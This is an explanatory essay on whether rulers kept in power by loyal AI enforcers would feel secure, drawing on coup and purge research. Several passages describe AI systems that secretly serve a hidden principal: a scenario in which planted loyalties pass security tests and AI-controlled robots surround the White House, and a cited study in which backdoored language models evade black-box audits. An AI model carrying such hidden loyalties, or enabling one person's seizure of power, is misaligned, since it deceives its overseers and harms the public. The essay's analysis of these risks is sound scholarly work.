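# Would rulers whose power is guaranteed by AI ever feel secure?

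## What is AI-guaranteed power, and what does feeling secure mean?

AI-guaranteed power is a hypothetical form of rule in which artificial intelligence, rather than the cooperation of other people, keeps a ruler in power. Every dictator so far has needed soldiers to fire on crowds, police to make arrests and clerks to run the ministries, and any of these people can refuse, desert or change sides. Sufficiently advanced AI might do their work instead. If it also took its orders from one person, that person could become very hard to remove. Researchers who study AI and politics have mostly asked how somebody might get into such a position. A further question is whether the ruler would then feel safe, and how he would treat people if he did not. The evidence on that comes from the study of dictatorships, from history and from the psychology of power, but none of the rulers it covers were kept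 in power by AI.

### How AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials

The main account of how a ruler might gain AI-guaranteed power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the AI strategy researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people to staff the armed forces, the civil service and the economy, which leaves those people with some power, whatever the constitution allows. The report describes their reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on rulers throughout history. A ruler has to earn and keep the allegiance of human staff, whereas developers could build allegiance into an AI workforce.

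In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a scenario that begins with rising tension between the United States and China and a rush to put AI into the armed forces, including robots that can fully replace human soldiers. The president argues that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have, and that nobody ever built a drone to check whether an order was lawful. Critics warn about where this could lead, but the president has many supporters and a habit of going after people who cross him, and he wins.

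After that, little of what happens looks like a coup. The president starts to ignore the limits on his office. When protesters turn out, he sends drones to clear the streets, which he could not have done with human troops. He probably makes the protesters go home rather than having them all shot, since he still gains from looking legitimate and has no reason to use more force than he needs. AI systems replace officials who don't do quite what he wants. If someone flatly refuses to go along, the president fires him and perhaps jails him, and everyone else takes note. On Davidson's telling, the president never needs a brilliant plan, because the rest is fairly obvious once the robots obey him.

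In Forethought's scenarios, the same result comes partly from loosely written rules. In one, developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. In another, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but judges allow it. A new ruler could also gain more control after taking power. Strikes would lose their force once AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could use AI systems to replace the allies who had helped him.

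AI enforcers are AI systems, including armed and surveillance systems, that do the coercive work of soldiers, police and informers. They would not be unconditionally loyal by default. Davidson and his colleagues expect considerable pressure, especially in the armed forces, to make such systems follow the law as well as the leader. This scenario also requires AI that surpasses top human experts in fields like weapons development and strategic planning, and comparably capable robots. In April 2025, Davidson and his colleagues judged this to be far beyond existing systems, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders found it plausible within five or ten years.

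The president in Davidson's story wants singular loyalty from his robots, meaning that they obey one person or a small group above any law or institution. This loyalty can be open, and he asks for it in public with a legal argument ready. Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than the person it appears to serve. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls the hidden beneficiary the "principal" and defines secret loyalty to include any model whose outputs or actions advance the principal's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. A ruler would see singular loyalty to himself as protection and secret loyalty to anyone else as about the worst flaw his guards could have. But a machine could appear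 singularly loyal to him while secretly serving someone else.

### How far the guarantee reaches

How much a ruler still has to fear depends on how much AI has taken over and who else has AI. It helps to distinguish three cases.

Under partial automation, AI does much of the surveillance and coercion, but many humans still hold posts that matter. This may be enough to take power. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and Davidson guesses that a tenth of an automated army would be enough if the rest responded to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. But this also means that a few battalions still under human command could be enough to overthrow a ruler already in office.

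Under a one-country guarantee, AI enforcers make resistance at home hopeless, but other powerful states remain. Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that seizing one country is a long way from controlling the world. No single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, and no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income. So a ruler with perfectly obedient police might still face foreign armies, hackers and AI.

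With a worldwide guarantee, one ruler's AI has no rival anywhere. This requires one country to pull away from all the rest and one person to control that country. Forethought thinks very rapid AI progress might bring about the first. Hadshar describes one route, in which a country or company has a monopoly on the most advanced AI and keeps growing faster than everyone else. By naive arithmetic, it would eventually hold more than 99% of the world's resources, though she adds that many complications make this less likely. This case is the most speculative, but it is also the one where the ruler would come closest to complete safety from other people.

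### Being safe and feeling safe

In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, Arnold Wolfers (1952) distinguished two meanings of security. A nation is objectively secure when nothing threatens what it has, and subjectively secure when it does not fear an attack. Wolfers was writing about states, but the distinction also applies to a single ruler. A ruler's objective security is how unlikely it is that anyone will overthrow him, kill him or make him powerless, and his felt security is how unlikely he believes that to be.

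An invented scenario in the Forethought report shows how a leader can feel secure without being secure. The US government puts a Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. He replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has those systems plant a hidden loyalty to him in everything they design. Rigorous security tests don't detect it, and the armed forces take delivery of drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. Until then, the president could have felt entirely safe with the strongest army in the world, even though he was already at Reeves's mercy.

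Suppose instead that Reeves never planted anything, so the drones really do answer to the president. But an adviser tells the president, correctly, that the tests would have come back clean even if Reeves had. From then on the president suspects Reeves behind every malfunction, and he feels hunted even though he is about as safe as a ruler can be.

Wolfers found that some nations exaggerate a danger and others underestimate it. Nobody can measure the chance of a future attack objectively, so often only hindsight shows how wrong they were. After the First World War, the French asked for extra guarantees, saying their position was exceptionally dangerous, and other members of the League of Nations suspected them of hysteria. Power did not guarantee a feeling of security either. Wolfers observed in 1952 that some weak and exposed countries considered themselves more secure than the United States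 did.

He also noticed that some nations treat as normal a level of threat that others find unbearable. Rulers must differ in the same way. If two rulers each put their chance of being overthrown this year at one in a hundred, one may be untroubled and the other may have the palace staff searched every morning. Felt security here means a ruler's estimate of that chance. How much a given estimate troubles him depends partly on his temperament.

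The president with the honest drones has a loyal AI and doesn't know it. To know it, he would need a test that a disloyal machine would fail, and a machine built to pass inspections might not fail any. A small-scale version of this problem already exists. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained language models to urge users towards extreme acts in favour of one particular politician under narrow conditions, and auditors who could only probe the models from outside mostly failed to catch it. Davidson raises the opposite error in the AXRP interview. A president who wrongly believes that his robot army is loyal will rely on it for his coup, and the coup may well succeed. The machines then replace him later, because his survival depends on their actual aims rather than on what he believes about them.

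### Fear as a reason for repression

Threat-driven repression is coercion that a ruler uses because he believes his power is in danger, rather than out of ideology, greed or cruelty. Jailing a general over a plot that the ruler only imagined therefore counts, but jailing him to take his oil company does not, even if he was in fact plotting. Rulers often have mixed motives, and outsiders can seldom tell how much each one mattered.

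People disagree about how much of dictators' harshness comes from fear. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 essay, argues that most of what looks like evil in such leaders comes from what they must do to stay in power. ("CEV", or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what a person would want with full knowledge and unlimited time to reflect.) On this view, a ruler who depends on a few powerful backers has to buy off cronies and crush rivals whatever he would personally prefer, and the essay suggests that Putin probably takes no pleasure in disposing of disloyal generals. A reader commented that plenty of people enjoy having power over others and get a distinct kick out of terrorising them. If the reader is right about a given ruler, making him safe would remove only some of his reasons for being harsh.

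Wanting safety does not keep the powerful peaceful either. Wolfers gave the example of France, which had every reason to be content with the 1919 settlement but still occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923 because it wanted more security than the settlement gave it.

Two more terms, personalist rule and purge, come from the study of dictatorship. Personalist rule is dictatorship in which decisions and appointments depend on one person rather than on a party, an army or a royal family. The think tank CNAS (2021) gives the example of Putin, who since 2000 has removed the checks that Russia's legislature, courts, regions and civil society placed on him, and has put loyalists in key posts. A ruler whose AI enforcers answer to him alone is a personalist ruler almost by definition, and he may not need loyalists. If the enforcers answer to a small group, its members still have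 to worry about one another. A purge is the forced removal of a member of the ruling circle by dismissal, prison, exile or death. A ruler who replaces his old allies with AI systems has purged them, even if his motive was efficiency rather than fear.

With these terms in place, the case for expecting a frightened and repressive ruler even behind a wall of obedient machines runs as follows.

1. AI enforcers remove the danger that comes from disloyal guards.
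2. Other dangers remain, or the ruler cannot tell that they have gone.
3. He therefore still feels threatened.
4. Rulers who feel threatened repress, so repression persists.

The first step makes a concession about the machines that goes too far under partial automation, because some of the guards are still human. Because of the "or" in step 2, the argument could hold even if a worldwide guarantee had removed every danger, provided that the ruler had no way of finding that out. Step 3 moves from danger, or doubt about danger, to fear, but Wolfers's nations with modest expectations of safety are a reminder that people can live with a threat. The last step relies on how past dictators behaved, all of whom had human beings to fear, and it leaves open whom the ruler would repress and how harshly.

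The opposing view is that safety would calm the ruler. Some people think it might even improve his character, because he would lose his reasons for being harsh once nobody could overthrow him.

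## Which of a ruler's old fears could loyal AI enforcers remove?

In Xenophon's *Hiero*, a Greek dialogue from the fourth century BC, the tyrant Hiero of Syracuse tries to convince the poet Simonides that tyranny makes a man miserable. He is afraid of crowds and of being alone, of going without guards and of the guards themselves. Simonides objects that soldiers on campaign face danger too, yet they post sentries, eat supper and sleep. Hiero replies that ordinary sentries are subject to laws and do their duty out of fear for their own safety, but a tyrant hires his guards the way a farmer hires harvesters, and the loyalty he needs from them is hard to find.

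Hiero is a character arguing a case, so the dialogue is weak evidence about how real tyrants felt, but his complaint about the guards is quite precise. AI enforcers loyal only to him would be the faithful sentries he couldn't hire, and they wouldn't need a law to keep them faithful. How much they would have helped a typical dictator depends on who usually overthrows dictators.

### Who removes dictators

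The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This excludes leaders who died naturally, lost an election or a vote of a ruling body, or handed power to a hereditary successor. He could establish what happened in 303 cases. Insiders removed 205 of these leaders (68%), and popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention ended the rule of 16.

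So Hiero was more right about the people close to him than about the crowd. Svolik uses "coup" for any forced removal by insiders, with or without soldiers, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Some of the 205 rulers therefore fell to colleagues without a mutiny by their guards. Loyal machines would still matter in such cases, because a ruler can ignore colleagues who tell him to go if the only armed force in the capital obeys him.

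Erin McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, reports from Svolik's data that the median dictator served three and a half years, or six excluding those who fell within their first year. The mean is 7.2 years because a few men stayed for decades, but only about one in ten reached twenty years. McGovern concludes that the average dictator lives in constant fear of losing power. This is inferred from how often rulers fall, since the dataset covers how and when they left office but not their state of mind. It's still a reasonable guess about anyone who knows what happened to his predecessors.

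How much a ruler has to fear also depends on what happens to him when his rule ends. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Dictator Demise Study* (2019) describes two contrasting cases from Algeria. Houari Boumediene died in office in 1978 of a rare blood disease, and rumours that he was poisoned still surface occasionally. His successor, Chadli Bendjedid, lost power to the military in 1992 and lived for another twenty years. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu lost control of a rally in Bucharest in December 1989, and within days a firing squad had shot him and his wife after a summary military trial. The political scientist Hein Goemans found in *Which Way Out?* (2008) that leaders who are forced out are much more likely to end up exiled, imprisoned or dead than leaders who leave by the normal procedure. A dictator can seldom count on a normal procedure, so he has reason to fear even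 a small chance of removal.

### The guardianship dilemma

Hiero's trouble with his guards is now called the guardianship dilemma. A dictator needs an armed force to hold off enemies outside his regime, such as crowds, rebels and foreign armies. To do this, the force needs weapons, training and officers who can coordinate with one another, which would also let it seize power. He can protect himself by splitting the army up or by promoting loyal mediocrities over able officers, but then the army may lose to his outside enemies.

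According to Jack Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, earlier theories held that rulers put protection against coups first and switch to building a competent army only when they expect a strong threat from outside. Paine's own argument starts from the fact that soldiers can betray a ruler either by staging a coup or by letting a popular uprising or a rebellion succeed.

Romania is an example of the second kind of betrayal. In December 1989, after nearly a decade of shortages, riots broke out in the town of Timișoara. The government called a rally in Bucharest so that Ceaușescu could condemn them, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He offered higher salaries, and when that didn't work, he ordered the security forces to clear the square. According to Svolik, they used force at first. Protests then spread across the country and the army refused to go on, which was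 enough to end Ceaușescu's rule without anyone in the army planning a coup.

Paine thinks this possibility explains why dictators distrust competent armies. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers can expect to keep their jobs under the next ruler and have little reason to shoot people to save the current one. On his account, a competent army reliably defends the ruler only when the rebels are radical enough to threaten everybody in the regime.

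Loyal AI enforcers would free a ruler from having to choose between an able army and a loyal one. He could build the most capable force possible, with no officers in it who might want his job. Drones would also have no reason to stand aside during an uprising, because they have no careers to protect under the next government. Making the enforcers loyal may be a very hard engineering problem, but solving it wouldn't weaken the ruler against rebels, as choosing a less able army for its loyalty would.

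Some scholars dispute how serious the guardianship dilemma was to begin with. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) concludes from a formal model that the usual logic is flawed. Officers who overthrow the government inherit its enemies, so the stronger those enemies are, the less attractive a mutiny becomes. If this is right, AI enforcers would add less protection against coups for rulers with strong foreign enemies, whose human officers already had a good reason to stay loyal, than for rulers with weak enemies and idle armies.

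### What loyal machines would change

If the machines really are loyal, and nobody except the ruler commands them, the old dangers change roughly as follows.

| Danger | Share of forced exits, 1946–2008 | Partial automation | One-country guarantee | Worldwide guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 68% | Reduced in the end, perhaps higher at first | Removed | Removed |
| Uprising or public pressure | 20% | Reduced | Removed | Removed |
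| Guards refusing to fire | No separate count | Reduced | Removed | Removed |
| Assassination | 7% | Slightly reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Foreign attack | 5% | Remains | Remains | Removed |
| Natural death | Not a forced exit | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Coups are the easiest danger for AI to deal with because they take so much organising. According to McGovern, plotters must find one another and talk, agree on who should replace the ruler, assign roles, establish that they have enough resources, and make believable promises to carry out the plan and share the spoils, usually all in secret. AI surveillance would make the talking much more dangerous. Plotters who escaped it would still have no troops to bring, because the ruler's enforcers would be loyal AI.

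A ruler is less secure under partial automation, and the danger may be greatest at the start. Officers who see that machines will soon replace them lose power gradually, so they have a reason to attempt a coup while they still have some. McGovern argues that a dictator who strips his allies of power raises the risk of a coup in the short term but lowers it in the long term, if he survives that long. Replacing soldiers with robots strips officers of power, so the same pattern seems likely.

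An uprising is harder for a ruler to prevent than a coup, because nobody has to organise it in advance. Ceaușescu's own government assembled the crowd that brought him down. But an unarmed crowd can rarely take power from a force that keeps obeying orders, which is why the army's refusal to obey mattered so much in Romania. Under a one-country guarantee, that refusal can't happen. Under partial automation, the ruler's safety depends heavily on whether the automated units can clear a square by themselves or need human operators, mechanics and drivers, who might leave their posts.

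Thirty of Svolik's dictators stepped down under pressure to democratise, and some presumably did so because they expected worse if they stayed. AI enforcers would remove that reason for leaving, but a ruler could still leave because he was tired or had been offered a comfortable exile.

Assassination is different from all of these because one person can do it. A cook or doctor with a grievance doesn't need the network, agreed successor or battalions that a coup does. AI enforcers could still help a good deal by screening visitors and food, watching for signs of planning, and replacing human bodyguards, who have the best access of anyone. The remaining danger would come from whoever is allowed near the ruler. He could reduce it to almost nothing by living among machines, but Hiero feared solitude too, and few people would want to live like that for thirty years.

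A worldwide guarantee wouldn't reduce the risk of assassination much. An assassin would no longer have a foreign government to pay or shelter him, but a cook could still poison the ruler. Neither guarantee would save the ruler from dying of old age.

### Rulers who were already safe from insiders

Some dictators have come close to this kind of safety without AI. Svolik separates contested autocrats, whose allies can credibly threaten to remove them, from established autocrats, who have gathered so much power that their allies no longer can. His examples of established autocrats include Stalin after the purges of the 1930s and Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba for half a century until he retired in 2008.

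In Svolik's account, a ruler escapes his allies' control step by step. A dictator usually starts as first among equals. No court can make him share power as agreed, so only his allies' threat to rebel restrains him. But the allies can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed, and each of them would suffer badly if it failed, so the dictator may get away with taking a little more than his share. That makes the next rebellion harder, which makes the next grab safer. After several successful grabs, the allies can no longer stop him. Svolik expects this to be rare, because the allies might act in time at any stage, but he also expects it to keep happening in all kinds of dictatorship.

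The way long-serving rulers leave office fits his account. In figures McGovern takes from Svolik, coups removed 78% of the dictators who lost power after one to five years, 74% of those who lost it in years six to ten, 52% in years eleven to fifteen, and only 12% of those who lasted 25 to 30 years. Her own data on dictators who took office from 1990 onwards show a similar pattern, although the long-serving group is tiny. Of the seven who had lasted at least fourteen years when they left, four left because of illness or old age, compared with four of the 106 others.

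Svolik uses a ruler's time in office as a stand-in for how much power the ruler has gathered, and then uses it to explain why the ruler stays in office, which McGovern calls somewhat tautological. A simpler explanation could also produce the same numbers. Some rulers may start out safe, say because their country has a small and contented army, while others start out in danger and fall early. The rulers left after twenty years would then all come from the safe group, even if none of them had become any safer along the way. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the data.

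This matters less for objective security than it might seem, because on either account some rulers have used human police to leave insiders little chance of removing them. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) begin a review of research on dictatorship by stating that "No dictator is inherently secure in office." Svolik could agree, since his established autocrats had to make themselves secure. AI enforcers would add a shorter and more dependable route to that security. A ruler could skip all or most of the years of risky power grabs if he could get control of the machines in one go.

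The established autocrats also show which dangers remain once insiders are no longer a threat. Stalin died after a stroke, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein. Loyal machines might well have saved Qaddafi, but they would have helped Saddam only if they could have defeated the United States Army.

### Enemies abroad

Of Svolik's 303 cases, 36 remain once coups, uprisings and public pressure are excluded, and 16 of those are foreign interventions. There are two reasons to think foreign attack would matter more to a ruler with AI enforcers than these figures suggest. First, a ruler who would otherwise have fallen to a coup after three and a half years might now live through thirty years of wars and crises, any of which could go badly for him. Second, the figures leave out some foreign influence, because Svolik's definition would count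 a coup that a foreign power encouraged as a coup if insiders carried it out. McGovern left out rulers who came to power before 1990 partly because, she argues, outside powers during the Cold War undermined leaders who might otherwise have lasted and propped up others who would have fallen. Soviet forces removed the popular Hungarian reformer Imre Nagy, for example, and the unpopular János Kádár then ruled for over thirty years with Soviet support.

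Foreign forces reached two sitting rulers in the first two months of 2026, although McGovern thought in 2016 that this kind of interference had become much weaker. In January, US commandos seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife in a night raid, and the couple have been in a Brooklyn jail since (Jamaica Observer, *Venezuela's ousted leader Maduro back in US court*, 2026). A judge has set their trial on drug trafficking charges for June 2027 (WPLG, *June 1 trial date set for Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro*, 2026). In October, prosecutors added allegations of human rights abuses during his presidency (PBS News, *New U.S. indictment charges former Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro with torture*, 2026). These allegations may be what most alarms a ruler in a similar position, because whatever his police have done at home could become a charge against him abroad.

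Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died on 28 February, in the first hour of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when a missile hit a meeting of senior officials in Tehran. He had been in power since 1989, long enough that, on Svolik's figures, he had little to fear from a coup, but he was still vulnerable to a foreign attack.

According to Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026), the air campaign killed a whole layer of Iran's political and military elite, including the security chief Ali Larijani, but the state quickly replaced them and went on fighting. Khamenei's son Mojtaba survived, reportedly with injuries, and took over, though he hadn't appeared in public by mid-June. The regime survived but its ruler died, so even a system that protects a regime perfectly may do little to protect the man at the top.

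Neither Maduro nor Khamenei had AI enforcers that could guarantee a ruler's power within one country, and such machines might not have saved them. Robot guards might defeat a commando raid, but surviving an air strike depends on air defence and secrecy, where the ruler's AI competes with an attacker's AI that also gets better at finding him. His safety therefore depends on how his defences compare with his strongest enemy's abilities, and perfect obedience at home doesn't change that. Nuclear weapons, which neither Venezuela nor Iran had, would probably help him more, because he could threaten retaliation. Loyal machines might make that threat more believable, since they would carry out his orders after his death, when his generals might prefer to make peace.

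Advanced AI could also give rivals a new reason to attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no major power would accept a rival building AI strong enough to dominate everybody else. If the project succeeded, the others would be at its owner's mercy, and if its builders lost control of the AI, everyone might suffer. Both risks give the others a motive to sabotage the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

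A ruler's rivals may decide to leave him alone if he is content with his own country, much as nuclear powers mostly leave one another's leaders alone. But they would have to believe that he was content, and it's hard to tell from outside whether a large data centre is running a police force or training AI for a bid to dominate other countries.

The sabotage could also disable the ruler's enforcers, because the computers they run on may be in the same buildings that a rival wants to destroy. Iran's forces kept fighting after losing their commanders because human soldiers can carry on without headquarters. An AI police force run from a few central sites might stop working all at once, and then the crowd and any remaining human officers would be dangerous to the ruler again on the same day as the foreign attack. He could guard against this by putting the AI on board each robot and keeping copies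 in many places. How well that would work depends on how much computing the enforcers need, which nobody knows yet.

Rulers of smaller countries might not be able to build such systems themselves. A ruler who bought his enforcers from a great power would be in something like Kádár's position, and would stay in office as long as his patron wanted him there.

Only a worldwide guarantee of a ruler's power would completely remove the danger from foreign enemies. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect other states to respond with sabotage if a ruler tries to get one. He would have to go through a period when those states could see him pulling ahead and were still strong enough to attack him.

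## Would lieutenants and relatives in office still be a threat?

Loyal AI enforcers protect a ruler from insiders only if nobody else can command them, and even a heavily automated state needs some people to keep the machines running. Somebody looks after the passwords and cryptographic keys that prove an order comes from the ruler. Engineers train the AI models and install updates, and technicians run the data centres. Unless the ruler types every instruction himself, aides pass on his orders and could alter them. Doctors, bodyguards and relatives can get close enough to harm him. An ordinary minister might be far less of a threat than he is now, since he would have no troops to call on and an AI system could do his job.

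Under partial automation, generals and police chiefs still belong on this list. Under either guarantee, the list could become very short, because AI systems might run the data centres and write the updates themselves. It probably wouldn't shrink to nothing, because the ruler needs somebody who can act for him when he is asleep or ill, and most people want some human company.

### Fifty insiders or five

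Suppose that 50 people hold posts like these, and that each has a 1% chance per year of turning on the ruler. The chance that all of them stay loyal for a year is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one turns is about 39%. With five people it is only about 5%. By reducing the number of people a ruler needs, AI could therefore make betrayal much rarer without making anyone more loyal. But over ten years the chance with five people also reaches 39%, and a ruler with AI enforcers may expect to stay for decades.

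The 1% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that people turn independently. A lost war or a frightening purge could turn many of them together. If all fifty always turned at the same moment, the yearly chance of betrayal would be only 1%, but a betrayal would leave the ruler with no loyal insiders. The calculation also assumes that all fifty have equal access, although one person with a master key could be more dangerous than the other 49 combined.

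Having fewer insiders may not make a ruler safer, because each one controls more and has fewer colleagues who might stop him. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of turning traitor in a given year. With fifty insiders, perhaps one traitor in twenty succeeds. With five, perhaps half do. The ruler's yearly chance of falling is about 2.5% in both cases, because the smaller circle has a tenth as many potential traitors but each is ten times as likely to succeed.

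Another omission is the number of people a plot needs. If it took five of the fifty, and they turned independently, the chance of five turning in the same year would be about one in 7,000. Plotters improve their odds by recruiting one another, which is slow and risky. An engineer who could redirect the machine enforcers single-handedly would not need to recruit anybody. A sensible ruler would therefore require several engineers to approve every change to the machines, so that a traitor among them would again need accomplices.

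### When dictators purge

A ruler can also deliberately shrink the circle by purging its members. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that dictators tend to purge when they are less at risk of a coup. Dismissing a powerful general may provoke him to stage a coup while he still can. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters ignored the new chief and took the key state buildings within 17 hours.

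Sudduth's formal model has two periods. In the first, the dictator decides how hard to purge, and the elite (mainly senior officers) decides whether to attempt a coup. If the elite waits, it bargains in the second period for a share of the country's resources by threatening a coup. A coup's chance of success is *p*₁ in the first period and, without a purge, *p*₂ in the second. A purge of strength *c* cuts the second chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*), and the elite waits as long as this is at least *p*₁.

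Suppose a coup has a 10% chance of succeeding now (*p*₁) and a 30% chance later (*p*₂). The dictator can then purge up to a strength of 2, which cuts the later chance from 30% to 10%. The officers tolerate this because a coup now would do no better. If he purged any harder, they would attempt a coup immediately. So he purges his rivals while they are temporarily weak because they would otherwise recover.

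To test this, Sudduth collected news reports of military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. She expected elites to be weak just after a successful coup, because the coup shows everyone that the new dictator has enough armed support to win. Dictators who took power this way were less likely than others to fall to another coup in about their first three years, and more likely to purge in about their first six. Purges were also more likely when a country's estimated coup risk fell below its usual level, though this result depends on the accuracy of the statistical model used to estimate the risk. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that dictators purge mainly when a coup is most likely.

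Purges are also fairly common. Sudduth's larger dataset, introduced in *Purging Militaries* (2021), lists 1,007 military purges between 1965 and 2005. It covers 566 leaders, including some who never purged anyone. In most regions, the chance of a purge in a given country and year was about one in four. Leaders who had purged once tended to do it again.

*To Purge or Not to Purge* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) traces 572 members of 16 ruling bodies, including the Soviet Politburo and Hitler's cabinet. Dictators purged 32% of the members who were there when the regime began, but only 11% of those who joined later. Founding members often have their own followers and know from experience which colleagues can keep a secret. Dictators imprisoned 23 of the 46 purged founders and executed two, but they executed 20 of the 45 purged latecomers. Goldring and Matthews think that killing a well-connected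 founder frightens his friends into plotting, whereas prison isolates him without making him a martyr. They chose the 16 bodies for variety rather than at random, and they call the evidence on punishments moderate.

For a ruler with AI enforcers, the founders would include the executives and engineers who helped him get control of the machines. They would know how he did it, and perhaps how somebody else could. Goldring and Matthews also found little evidence that dictators purged people with military or security backgrounds more often than civilians. A lieutenant might therefore still look dangerous after losing his soldiers.

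Being related to the ruler doesn't protect an official either. North Korea's ruler, Kim Jong Un, dismissed his powerful uncle, Jang Song Thaek, at a party meeting in 2013 and then had him executed. In *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, Goldring and Matthews describe the execution as untypical, since prison is the most common punishment. Relatives can also be dangerous to the ruler. By one estimate, Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew Teodoro Obiang, the deputy defence minister, feared he would be next, and in 1979 he overthrew Macías and had him shot.

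Researchers disagree about whether purges make rulers safer. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, reports that a military purge in the past three years lowers the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13%. But Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, found that purges were associated with a higher risk of coups between 1950 and 2004. In a study of cabinets from 1967 to 2020, Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals*, found that dismissing ministers raised a ruler's risk of removal, while moving them to other posts lowered it. Both effects could be real, since a purge weakens its targets but also frightens those who remain. If the ruler had loyal AI enforcers, that fear would matter less, because most of the people who remained would have no means of acting on it.

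A failed coup gives a ruler both a reason and an opportunity to take more power. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin studied 139 failed coups in dictatorships between 1946 and 2010, using a score for personalist rule from 0 to 1. The score rose by an average of 0.06 in the year after a failed coup, compared with 0.009 in years without a coup attempt. After officers tried to overthrow Muammar Qaddafi in 1975, he cut Libya's ruling council from twelve members to five, and two years later he abolished it. If a ruler's security forces were only partly automated, a failed coup would be an obvious moment for him to automate the rest.

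### Striking before being replaced

Such a handover could itself cause a coup. If *p*₁ is 30% and *p*₂ is 10%, the officers in Sudduth's model attempt a coup immediately, even if the dictator hasn't purged anybody, because their chances will never be as good again. Generals who know that robots will replace their troops next year are in this position. Sudduth notes that buying them off may not work if the shift in power is large and rapid. Perhaps no payment now could make up for losing all their influence later, and the ruler would have to persuade them that he would keep paying.

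Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains why lieutenants wouldn't believe a ruler's promises. In his model, a ruler collects the income of an island and needs captains to fight the challengers who turn up from time to time. He promises the captains a share, but once he has won he is tempted to keep it. He pays because the captains meet at a court, where they would hear about it if he cheated one of them. They would then all stop trusting him, and he would face the next challenger alone.

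Suppose the island yields 100 a year, the captains' pay totals 30 a year, and a challenger arrives every five years on average. The ruler wins half of these fights if he has captains and none if he doesn't. If he discounts future income at 5% a year, then by Myerson's formulas paying the captains honestly is worth about 467 to him and cheating them is worth 400, so he pays.

Myerson did not consider AI, but it is easy to add to his model. If robots defeat every challenger without any captains, paying the captains honestly is worth 1,400 to the ruler and cheating them is worth 2,000. The captains can work out before the robots arrive that any promise to keep them on will become worthless once the robots are in use.

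The ruler could make his promise believable by leaving his lieutenants with real power, for example by building enforcers that act only when a council of officials agrees. Myerson concludes that a strong leader does best with a court that could bring him down. But a ruler who accepts such a court gives up the guarantee he wanted from the machines. He could instead build the promise into the machines, so that they protect his officials' jobs and pensions even against him. The machines would then no longer be loyal to him alone, and the officials would have to trust that he could not retrain the machines.

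Officers may still fail to stage a coup before the ruler automates their units. A coup needs many of them to act together, and the ruler can automate one unit at a time while hiding his progress and telling the remaining commanders that their jobs are safe. Each automated unit removes troops who could have joined a coup, so officers who wait until they are sure they will be replaced may no longer have enough troops to succeed.

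In Sudduth's model a purge takes effect only after a delay, because dismissed officers keep their followers for a while. Sharif dismissed Musharraf without allowing for this delay. Drones would not follow a dismissed general out of loyalty, and the ruler could cancel his access to them in seconds. The danger is therefore greatest between the day officers learn of the plan to replace them with machines and the day enough machines are working to defeat them. The ruler is safer if this period is short, so he has a reason to automate quickly and in secret.

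### If the lieutenants could never recover

If the ruler gets through this period, he should no longer have the fear behind ordinary coup-proofing purges. Sudduth's dictators purge because their rivals' weakness is temporary, but loyal enforcers could make it permanent. Both *p*₁ and *p*₂ would then be close to zero, and in her model the dictator doesn't purge at all, because a purge always has some downside for him and could only reduce a danger that has almost disappeared.

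This result depends on the ruler believing the weakness is permanent. Sudduth's account of Xi Jinping gives reason for doubt. On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang Youxia, its highest-ranking general, for unspecified violations of law and political discipline. Xi had by then removed five of the six generals on the Central Military Commission since 2022. Many of the officers he purged owed their promotions to him, and observers had regarded Zhang as a close ally.

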